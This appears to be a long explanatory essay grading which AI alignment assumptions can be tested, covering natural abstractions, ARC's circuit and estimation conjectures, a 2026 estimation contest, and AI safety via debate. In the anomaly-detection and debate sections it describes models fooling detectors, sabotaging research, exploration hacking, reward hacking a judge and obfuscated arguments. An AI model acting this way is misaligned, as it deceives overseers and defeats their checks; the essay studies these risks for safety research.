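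In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues obtained much higher scores by comparing text models with each other. They trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it assigns to pieces of text, into another's. The training data included no text that both models had embedded, so the translator had to rely on the overall shape of the two collections of embeddings. Its translations scored up to 0.92 against the true embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. But the models had all learned from human writing, so their common structure may come from us rather than from the world.

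Fabian Gröger and colleagues re-measured the convergence in 2026, and their results suggest that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measuring method. Larger networks can score higher on standard similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. When they corrected for this using the scores that shuffled data would give, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Different models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

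The number of pictures also affects neighbour scores. In a set of a thousand pictures with eleven dogs, two models that can both recognise dogs will give each dog the same ten neighbours, the other ten dogs. In a set of a million pictures with eleven thousand dogs, the neighbours match only if both models also place the same dogs closest together.

Convergence might also have a cause other than the world's structure. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof about simplified networks whose layers do only linear arithmetic. Even if two such networks differ in width, depth and training data, every layer of one will match every layer of the other, up to a rotation. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property, but stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds the ones that have it. If the same is true of realistic networks, their agreement is partly a product of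 the training procedure's inductive bias, and is weaker evidence about learners trained in other ways, such as people. The proof also suggests at least six ways in which the match can break down.

### How "natural" can change after a test

Suppose a network trained on years of video had no concept of snow. A defender could point out, as Wentworth has, that people on a tropical island don't need the concept either. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are available to any mind, not that every mind uses all of them. If the network instead had several concepts where we have one, the defender could answer that it had divided snow more finely, which Wentworth also allows.

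If a network didn't learn the concept of justice, a defender of the hypothesis might decide that justice was never a natural concept. One commenter on Wentworth's project suspects that "justice" depends on human social instincts in a way that "tree" doesn't. That may well be right, but if researchers identify natural concepts by seeing which ones networks learn, no network can lack a natural concept.

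The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* led to an exchange about what could count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. A defender did not count systems with different abstractions as evidence against the hypothesis, and saw the hypothesis as more a claim about environments. The critic then asked what would count as strong evidence against it.

Wentworth has made at least one prediction that is harder to adjust. He expects natural abstractions to be discrete, so no two minds should have concepts of snow that are extremely similar but different. He argues that this is why people can learn a word's meaning from a few examples, since otherwise there would be too many nearby meanings to rule out. A network that needed thousands of labeled examples to learn an everyday human concept, despite having already seen plenty of instances of it, would count against this prediction.

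### A version that could fail

The following experiment uses that prediction to test the second and third claims. Everyone agrees on the rules before training begins.

1. A referee draws 100 nouns at random from a published list of common words for visible things, such as "tree" and "cup". Two groups of people label a set of pictures for each noun, including look-alikes such as plastic plants. If the groups agree on fewer than 95 per cent of the pictures, the referee replaces the noun.
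2. Three laboratories each train a different family of model on separate video footage, without any text or labels. One model is a transformer that fills in hidden parts of a scene, another is a convolutional network that learns to match two views of the same scene, and the third is a recurrent network that predicts the next frame. Each noun must appear often in all the footage, and each model must reach a stated score on its own training task.
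3. For each noun and each model, the referee trains a simple probe on 20 labelled pictures and tests it on 1,000 others, half of which show the object.
4. A noun passes if the probes are right at least 90 per cent of the time in all three models.

The claim is that at least 80 per cent of the nouns on the published list would pass, and it counts as refuted if 70 or fewer of the 100 nouns tested pass. If the claim were true, the experiment would wrongly refute it at most about 1 per cent of the time. If only 60 per cent of the listed nouns would pass, the experiment would refute the claim about 98 per cent of the time.

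These rules exclude the easiest ways to explain away a negative result. Defenders of the hypothesis cannot say that the models never saw the objects or fell short of the agreed standard of competence, and they cannot drop a noun as unnatural once the results are in. If they think the thresholds are too strict, they have to propose others before the experiment.

A good enough network might make any category easy to learn, so the referee should also test artificial categories as a control, such as one made up of half the cups and half the trees. If the probes learn these just as quickly, a high score is little evidence about which concepts are natural. The referee should also check whether the models agree with one another about the look-alikes. If they agree with one another but not with people, the experiment is evidence against the claim that the models' shared concepts are human ones, but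 not against convergence.

The first claim needs a different test. Researchers could simulate a named set of physical systems in detail and measure how many numbers describing one region they need to predict what happens in a distant region. They might claim that ten numbers capture 95 per cent of the predictable information in at least 80 per cent of the systems. As with the nouns, someone other than the claim's supporters should draw the systems at random from an agreed list.

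| Claim | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A good stochastic latent implies a deterministic one, with errors at most a fixed multiple as large | Cheaply checkable | The first proof failed; a computer has checked a second |
| Ten numbers suffice for most of a named set of simulated systems | Checkable by rerunning | Untested in this form |
| Three named model families learn 80 per cent of the listed nouns from 20 examples | Checkable by rerunning | Untested in this form; existing comparisons find partial agreement between models |
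| Much more capable future systems will share these concepts | Checkable only by proxy | Depends on whether agreement grows with capability |
| Most systems have short summaries, for some choice of chunks | Not checkable as stated | Another choice might always succeed |
| A wide variety of minds converge on the natural abstractions | Not checkable as stated | Names neither the minds nor the abstractions |

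A failure in the noun experiment would do little immediate harm to developers who work with language models. Training a model to predict human writing strongly pushes it to learn human concepts, whether or not those concepts are natural abstractions. The failure would matter more for systems that learn mainly from cameras and other sensors, like the predictor in the diamond vault. Developers of such a system would have to teach it human concepts deliberately, and could no longer assume that a few examples would be enough to identify the concept they meant.

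## What changes when an alignment assumption is stated as mathematics?

Arguments about whether honest reporting is "simple" or a concept is "natural" are often about what those words mean. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to avoid this by stating some of its own assumptions as mathematics, which makes it clearer what would refute them. But refuting one of them would solve a famous open problem, and another still depends on an undefined word.

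The organisation wants to explain trained networks well enough to estimate how often they would do something catastrophic, even if they have never done it in a test. An algorithm would use these explanations, so they could be as incomprehensible to people as the networks themselves. The plan assumes that such explanations exist.

### A reason for every outrageous coincidence

Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, has suggested why this is reasonable. It would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits. Gowers holds that such coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one for π.

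The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit is a set of connected gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if you can always work out each gate's inputs from its outputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three wires and flips the third bit if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different inputs give an output of 0.

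The circuits in the conjecture have 3n wires. A circuit is "zero-avoiding" if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. If n = 5, the circuit has 15 wires, and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of their outputs has a 1 in 32 chance of ending in five zeros, so about 32 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or about 8 in 10¹⁵, and it shrinks extremely fast as n grows.

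Zero-avoiding circuits do exist. One example flips every bit, so the zeros at the end always become ones. This circuit has an obvious structure that explains why it avoids zeros, and the conjecture is that every zero-avoiding circuit has an explanation that a computer can check. More precisely, there is an algorithm V that reads a circuit C and a string π, called the advice, runs in polynomial time, and satisfies two conditions:

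- For every zero-avoiding circuit C, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no π at all.

The suggested way to draw a random circuit is to use n² layers of n gates, connect the wires at random, and choose each gate from the 40,320 reversible gates with three wires.

The advice doesn't have to be a proof, and V may accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires alone and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ combinations of the scrambled bits matter, so the chance that the circuit is zero-avoiding is about 37 per cent. The Alignment Research Center thinks that pointing out the untouched wires should be enough for V to accept. V would then also accept the 63 per cent of such circuits that are not zero-avoiding. The second condition permits this because very few random circuits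 leave a third of their wires alone.

### Two versions that failed, and NP = coNP

The first version of the conjecture was about circuits with a single output bit, and the supposed coincidence was that the output is always 1. This turned out not to be much of a coincidence, because under some of the most natural ways of drawing random circuits, most circuits give the same output for every input. A verifier could also do without advice by trying a few inputs and accepting if every output was 1.

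The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer helps, because even a typical circuit outputs all zeros only about once in 2ⁿ tries, or about once in 10³⁰ if n is 100. But random circuits of this kind still did not behave enough like random functions. The final version uses deep random reversible circuits because cryptographers conjecture that these look like random permutations.

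The conjecture is a weaker form of NP = coNP, which would mean that every false statement in an NP problem has a short, easily checked proof that it is false. Most researchers doubt that NP = coNP.

The connection comes from a simple construction. For any puzzle whose proposed solutions x are easy to check, one can build a circuit that takes x, some unused bits y and n further bits z. The circuit leaves z unchanged if x solves the puzzle and flips every bit of z if it doesn't. An input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in zeros only if x is a solution, so the circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when the puzzle has no solution. (The footnote describing this construction mistakenly has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable".) If V had to reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, rather than just 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP =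 coNP.

The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which means that nobody could prove or disprove it from those axioms. This is because a proof would have to rule out the extremely unlikely possibility that some circuit avoids zeros by chance. The organisation still thinks it is realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works.

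### An analysis of what could refute the conjecture

The analysis in this subsection is not the Alignment Research Center's own.

Suppose someone publishes a verifier and claims that it accepts advice for at most 1 per cent of random circuits of a certain size. A referee could draw 100 such circuits and publish them. If a critic found accepted advice for six of them, that would be strong evidence against the claim, since six or more would have accepted advice only about 0.05 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 per cent. Anyone could check the critic's finding by running the verifier six times. But if critics found nothing, the claim could still be false, because it is about whether accepted advice exists, not whether anyone can find it.

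The claim that the verifier accepts some advice string for every zero-avoiding circuit is harder to refute. A critic could design a circuit to be zero-avoiding, but would then have to show that the verifier rejects every possible advice string. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, so except in very small cases, the critic would need a proof about how the verifier works.

Scrambling a circuit wouldn't necessarily help the critic. Suppose the critic took the circuit that flips every bit and scrambled it until nobody could see why it avoided zeros. The critic's record of the scrambling could serve as the advice, much as whoever scrambled a program could supply an extractor for the knowledge-of-exponent assumption.

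The conjecture is only that some polynomial-time verifier works, so showing that one verifier fails would not refute it. A critic would have to prove that every polynomial-time verifier fails.

An unconditional disproof of the conjecture would also settle P versus NP. If NP equalled coNP, every zero-avoiding circuit would have a short proof that it avoids zeros. A verifier that checked those proofs would satisfy the conjecture, since almost no random circuit is zero-avoiding. A disproof would therefore show that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. A conditional refutation, like that of KEA2, is a more realistic hope. It would derive the failure of every verifier from some other hardness assumption.

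A disproof of the conjecture would be easy for outsiders to check, but it may be too hard for anyone to find. The formal statement at least lets people attack particular verifiers.

The Alignment Research Center says a disproof of the formal statement might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change its research direction. It also says the statement could be true or false for reasons unrelated to explanations, and thinks an uninteresting proof of this kind is more likely than such a disproof. For example, if somebody found a clever verifier that worked just by trying inputs, the organisation would want to revise the statement.

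### Estimating without sampling

The organisation's more recent work is about the practical problem of training a model until it almost never produces catastrophic outputs, assuming developers have a detector that recognises them. If a catastrophe occurs once in 10¹⁸ inputs, developers would need to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one.

Knowing how the model works could save most of this effort. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three independent things happen, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸.

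The organisation's "matching sampling principle" is that an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling if it has a good enough explanation of the network. The network M has weights θ and receives two inputs. One is a context c, and the other is a random input x, over which we want the average output. The order of the quantifiers is important:

1. For every architecture M, there is an estimator G.
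2. For all weights θ, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
3. For every tolerance ε, G meets three requirements. It runs in at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times. Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. It is also "mechanistic".

In symbols, the error requirement is

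E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs. For a network that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, ε = 0.01 allows about 10,000 runs and a typical error of half a percentage point.

An earlier version had no context, so the explanation π could contain the right answer. With a 100-bit context, there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many for π to list. G only has to be accurate on average over contexts, because a context might encode a complicated program, and π cannot explain every possible program in advance.

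To see why a mechanistic estimator might match sampling, imagine a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple calculation predicts 50 per cent. Ten thousand samples would reveal the difference. If the difference exists because different gates reuse the same inputs, π can record that reuse. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. Then π can record that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and G can try all 1,024 combinations.

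### The word "mechanistic"

Without the third requirement, that the estimator be mechanistic, the principle would be trivially true, because ordinary sampling already meets the other two on average. But the Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the network's structure, without relying on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

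Suppose a network has 20 input bits, and G's explanation suggests only that the average output is 0. G evaluates the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but G has to output 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because those 100 results give it no structural reason to revise its estimate for the other inputs. If the network always outputs 1, G's estimate will be badly wrong until someone supplies an explanation that shows why.

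The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which gives one researcher's personal view, has a similar example about whether numbers have an even or odd number of prime factors. It adds that a mechanistic estimator may examine randomly chosen cases, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others. The essay also says that it won't give readers a complete sense of the concept.

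This makes the principle hard to refute, and as it stands it can't be checked. The organisation reasons that if G does worse than sampling, π can't have explained the structure fully. A critic would therefore have to show that no explanation of the permitted length works for any possible estimator, and would first need a definition of "mechanistic" to know which estimators to consider.

The assumption also guarantees only that a good explanation exists, which doesn't help a developer who can't find it. In a "train and explain" version, for every training algorithm T there is an explaining algorithm E that watches the training and produces the explanation π in about the same time. If this worked, producing a model with its explanation would take roughly twice as much computation as training the model alone. Anyone who names T, E and G has made a claim that others can test by rerunning all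 three.

### Wide networks and deep networks

The organisation has tested the idea mainly on networks with random weights, which should contain little structure to explain. The weights serve as the context, so no advice is needed.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cumulant propagation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic kind of neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. The method calculates statistics, called cumulants, for the numbers in each layer from the cumulants of the layer before, instead of feeding inputs through the network. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of numbers vary together, and higher orders measure how the distribution departs from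 a bell curve. Tracking more orders gives a better estimate of the network's average output but takes longer.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and large enough width n, the best version of their method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes that the error target is small enough and that each layer applies a polynomial. Their experiments instead used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On networks with width 256 and 4 hidden layers, the method beat sampling for computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

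The method is weakest on deep networks. Its error is conjectured to be at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and K is the highest order tracked. With K = 3, going from 8 layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 64. The conjecture doesn't specify the constant, so no single measurement could refute it, but experiments could show whether errors grow faster than the formula allows.

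Trained networks are even harder. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final layer.

### A contest to beat the method

In May 2026 the organisation and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a competition to estimate the average outputs of random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would be mechanistic and avoid black-box sampling entirely. The organisers changed the networks twice:

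| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Computing budget per network | Main prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May 2026 | 256 | 8 | 68 billion operations | None |
| Phase 1, June–July | 256 | 32 | 272 billion | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 trillion | $100,000 |

In each round, the budget was enough to run the network about 65,000 times. According to AIcrowd, an entry's score is its mean squared error on the last layer multiplied by the share of the budget it uses, and lower scores are better. The share has a minimum value so that inaccurate methods can't win by using very little of the budget. Plain sampling gains nothing from a larger share, since doubling the number of runs halves the error but doubles the multiplier. Final rankings come from a private test on new networks.

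No formula gives the correct averages, so the organisers estimate them with about 15,000 times as much sampling as contestants can do, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). To check a score, an outsider would have to repeat this sampling, which is far more work than checking a solved RSA challenge.

Limits on computation are also difficult to enforce. One contestant disclosed that the scoring software counted only about half the arithmetic in one operation, which nearly doubled the computation available. The organisers also removed two Phase 1 entries whose errors were lower than any published technique could explain.

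### Sampling did well in Phase 1

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), gives more detail. Jamesrahenry compiled it with a language model's help from contestants' own reports and the public leaderboard as it stood before the private test.

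Many of the strongest documented entries ran every network on the same fixed set of points, spread evenly in all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that such a method scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. The census also describes a team whose improved version of cumulant propagation had 77 per cent less error than the third-order method of Wu and colleagues. On the same networks, its error was still nearly eight times that of a method using a fixed set of points.

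To estimate how well methods based on averages and pairwise statistics could do, another contestant supplied the exact values at every layer. Even with these values, the method would have placed only about fifth. This is evidence against one family of mechanistic methods at this width and depth, but others may do better. The entry ranked first after the organisers' corrections scored about 35 times better than plain sampling, and its author had not published the method when the census appeared.

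jamesrahenry also compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling at different widths and depths. At a width of 64, sampling overtook it before 24 layers. At a width of 1,024, this didn't happen until at least 48 layers. The two were about equal at Phase 1's width of 256 and depth of 32. This fits the account that Wu and colleagues give, in which depth is a problem mainly when a network is narrow.

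The two approaches also overlap. One Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes 75 per cent of its estimate from an analytic method and 25 per cent from sampling, and reports an error about 25 per cent below its baseline.

### What the contest can refute

The contest can't refute the matching sampling principle, because contestants test only the methods they think of, and the principle is only that some estimator exists. The principle also allows a mechanistic method to be slower than sampling by any fixed factor, so a method that always took eight times as long as sampling to reach the same accuracy would still satisfy it.

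Taken literally, the prediction that the best methods avoid sampling is about the best possible algorithms, which might not have been discovered. We can use the contest to test it if we read it as a forecast about the winning entries. The Phase 1 reports suggest that this forecast was wrong for networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep.

AIcrowd says the organisers then made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant methods more competitive. This is sensible if the aim is to improve those methods, but it makes Phase 2 a weaker test of the prediction. With K = 3, the conjectured error bound for the Phase 2 networks is 1/512 of the bound for the Phase 1 networks. A Phase 2 win for mechanistic methods would support the prediction only for relatively wide, shallow networks.

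Someone also has to decide which entries are mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center's rough rule is that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. A method that evaluates the network at a fixed set of points satisfies this rule, but it usually assumes that the network's behaviour at those points is representative, which is not allowed under the Center's fuller description of a mechanistic method. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) leaves this kind of judgement to the Center, which awards separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the ideas it considers most useful. That is reasonable for a prize, but to test its own prediction, the Center would do better to publish a rule and a range of widths and depths beforehand and have an outsider classify the entries.

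### Why someone has to watch the training

Program obfuscation, which cryptographers can now build from falsifiable assumptions, is a serious obstacle to finding explanations. If someone obfuscated a network's weights, studying them would reveal nothing useful that you couldn't learn by running the network. The Alignment Research Center essay accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would then be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching the training and recording each new piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it.

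The comparison with knowledge assumptions suggests when this might work. If a training algorithm builds an understandable network and then scrambles it, an explaining algorithm that sees every step can keep the original. But if the training process takes in data or code that somebody else has already scrambled, an explaining algorithm chosen beforehand would have to unscramble it. Auxiliary input creates the same difficulty for extractors. The formal "train and explain" version partly avoids this by allowing E to depend on T, so E could have the unscrambled code built in, but a developer who didn't know the code existed couldn't write that E.

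| Statement | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named verifier rejects 99 per cent of random circuits of a given size | Cheaply checkable | Needs a candidate verifier |
| The same verifier accepts advice for every zero-avoiding circuit | Checkable by exhaustive search in tiny cases, otherwise only through a proof | Needs a candidate verifier |
| Some verifier does both (the no-coincidence conjecture) | Cheaply checkable if anyone finds a disproof | Open; a disproof would imply P ≠ NP |
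| Cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide random networks of fixed depth | Cheaply checkable for the theorem, by rerunning for the experiments | Proved for polynomial functions; supported by tests with ReLU |
| The winning contest entries avoid sampling | Checkable by rerunning, given a rule for what counts as sampling | Phase 1 reports count against it |
| A named E and G match sampling for networks trained by a named T | Checkable by rerunning | Partial progress in one simple case |
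| The matching sampling principle | Not checkable as stated | "Mechanistic" has no definition |

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Even with a good estimator, a model could still fool the catastrophe detector. In the diamond vault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, but a thief could produce the same video by placing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed method that would explain why a model's outputs normally look good, then flag any output that looks good for a different reason.

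In 2025 the Alignment Research Center outlined a plan to train models against both alarms, penalising any model that caused a detected catastrophe or triggered the anomaly detector. But this needs a precise account of when two outputs have the same reason. The later Alignment Research Center essay concedes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Its author can't explain how the idea would work and doubts that anyone else at the organisation can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

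Mechanistic anomaly detection therefore cannot be checked as stated. Until someone makes it precise, even a perfect estimator would measure only how often the detector raises an alarm. If a model had learned to fool the detector, that rate would be low and falsely reassuring.

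## Which assumptions behind AI safety via debate can be tested?

Debate's guarantees resemble a cryptographic reduction more than those of any other alignment proposal. Its theorems state that honest answers win under certain conditions. A 2025 plan for using debate lists the other assumptions a developer would need. Researchers can already test several of these assumptions, but the latest experiments mostly concern the judge.

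### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two AI models argue over an answer, a person or a weaker model decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long piece of code. One model writes it, and the other claims that one function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, they disagree only about which version of a library is installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

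The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge works in polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) explains that such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length. The judge can get the answer from a single game between perfect players, without examining every possible game, but real debaters don't play perfectly.

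### A flaw that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose x is the product of two large primes, and one debater claims that x is prime. That debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that x isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false, but finding out which one would mean factoring x.

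The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the challenged range into ten, the honest debater's chance of guessing right six times in a row is one in a million. Barnes called this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments arose naturally in her experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover–estimator debate, in which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

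In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10 per cent chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Each subclaim then has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and "x is prime" has no chance. If the prover picks a range at random and bets that 90 per cent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. To gain on average, it would need better information than the estimator has about where the factor is.

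### The stability assumption

The estimator can also cheat. Suppose a correct argument has twelve steps, all of which must be right. The estimator could claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each estimate is then off by only about 8 percentage points, but together they imply that the conclusion is certainly false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by assuming stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. For the twelve-step argument, ρ is 12.

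Now suppose the conclusion is that most of twelve studies favour a drug, and eight of them do. Overturning it takes errors in two of those eight. If a random pair of the eight is wrong each time, each favourable study is wrong a quarter of the time and the conclusion is always wrong. This is the worst case, so ρ is 4. If each subclaim has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion about the studies is wrong at most 4 per cent of the time, compared with up to 12 per cent for the twelve-step argument.

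The main theorem makes two guarantees, where d is the number of levels of splitting:

- A prover that answers correctly, and can split its answer into stable arguments whose subclaims it can also answer, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions it answers correctly.

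Correct answers therefore receive the highest reward. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol may reject correct but unstable arguments without rewarding false ones. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because every step matters, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such proofs to a proof checker such as Lean.

The second guarantee resembles a reduction, since the proof turns any prover into an estimator that beats that prover. But the construction requires the correct answer at every step, so nobody can carry it out, and training has to find the estimator some other way. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. For twelve subclaims, the bound on the extra computation includes a factor of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, so debaters would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

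The version of the theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it.

### What a developer would have to assume

A safety case sets out a developer's reasoning and evidence that a particular use of a system won't cause unacceptable harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

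The argument makes four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means answering correctly most of the time, continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and a few errors can't cause a disaster. The table lists the assumptions behind these claims. Buhl and colleagues suggest some of the tests, such as retraining one debater against a frozen opponent, but they did not assign the grades.

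| Assumption | Result that would refute it | Ground truth needed | Main cost | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither debater could do much better with another strategy | A retrained opponent does much better against a frozen debater | None beyond the judge's verdicts | More training and many debates | Checkable by rerunning |
| The debaters aren't avoiding strategies that would earn high rewards | The developer's detection method misses a model trained to do this | The strategy that experimenters taught the model to avoid | Training several such models | Checkable only by proxy |
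| Obfuscated arguments don't pay | A trained prover profits from false claims that numbers are prime | The factors | One or more training runs | Checkable by rerunning |
| Most research questions have stable arguments that the prover can find | Small errors in subclaims often reverse correct conclusions | Answers to the questions and subclaims | Hundreds of questions or more | Checkable only by proxy |
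| A debate that explored every branch would reach the truth | A complete debate on a small question supports a false answer | Answers to small questions | Up to thousands of judgments per question | Checkable only by proxy |
| Judges make few systematic errors | A persuasive model pushes their error rate above a stated limit | Answers hidden from the judges | About 100 judgments per test | Checkable by rerunning if answers are known, otherwise only by proxy |
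| Continued training keeps errors rare during use | Errors increase when the type of question changes | Answers checked by experts | Weeks of monitored use | Checkable only by proxy |
| Serious harm takes many bad actions | Testers get a sabotaged paper past the checks with only a few | The testers' record of the sabotage | Weeks of expert work | Cheaply checkable |

The assumption that neither debater could do much better is like a hardness assumption, because a single much better strategy would refute it. But the theorem's margins are tiny. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/256. The theorem guarantees that the model answers at least 95 per cent of questions correctly only if both debaters are within 1/25,600 of their best possible payoffs.

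If payoffs typically vary by 0.5 from one debate to the next, measuring the average that precisely takes about 164 million debates. The theorem also requires stable, answerable arguments for all but one question in 25,600. Confirming that with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 77,000 questions without finding a failure. Training might succeed under much looser conditions, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

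Exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them, is harder to test for. For example, a model might avoid making a good counterargument in order to hide it from people. An opponent retrained from the same model might avoid the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a robust safeguard against this a major gap. Experimenters could train a model to hold back in a known way and check whether a detection method works on it, but as with planted secrets, the planted behaviour may be easier to detect than exploration hacking that arises without being planted.

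Debate needs the assumption about exploring every branch because a debate follows only one path through the possible arguments. If each claim splits into twelve subclaims, a complete debate three levels deep would need 1,728 final judgments, so researchers could run one on a small question. The assumption might fail if a debater used a word in different senses in different branches, since a judge who sees one branch at a time wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues say that cross-examination would catch this, but prover–estimator debate doesn't include it.

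### What recent experiments found

Three experiments from 2026 used much simpler debates that did not recursively split claims into subclaims. They therefore show little about stability or obfuscated arguments, but they test judges and training.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model soon learned to get wrong solutions accepted. In the debate version, the same model also wrote critiques, and the reward for a critique was the share of the judge's eight votes that the solution didn't get.

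Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without debate and 74.7 per cent with it, compared with 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest figures. It also kept accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters because developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop.

However, this depended on a word limit for critiques. In preliminary runs without one, critiques grew longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

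*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked claims less often when there was a critic. Five pairs is a small sample, but a developer could test for both problems beforehand with few resources.

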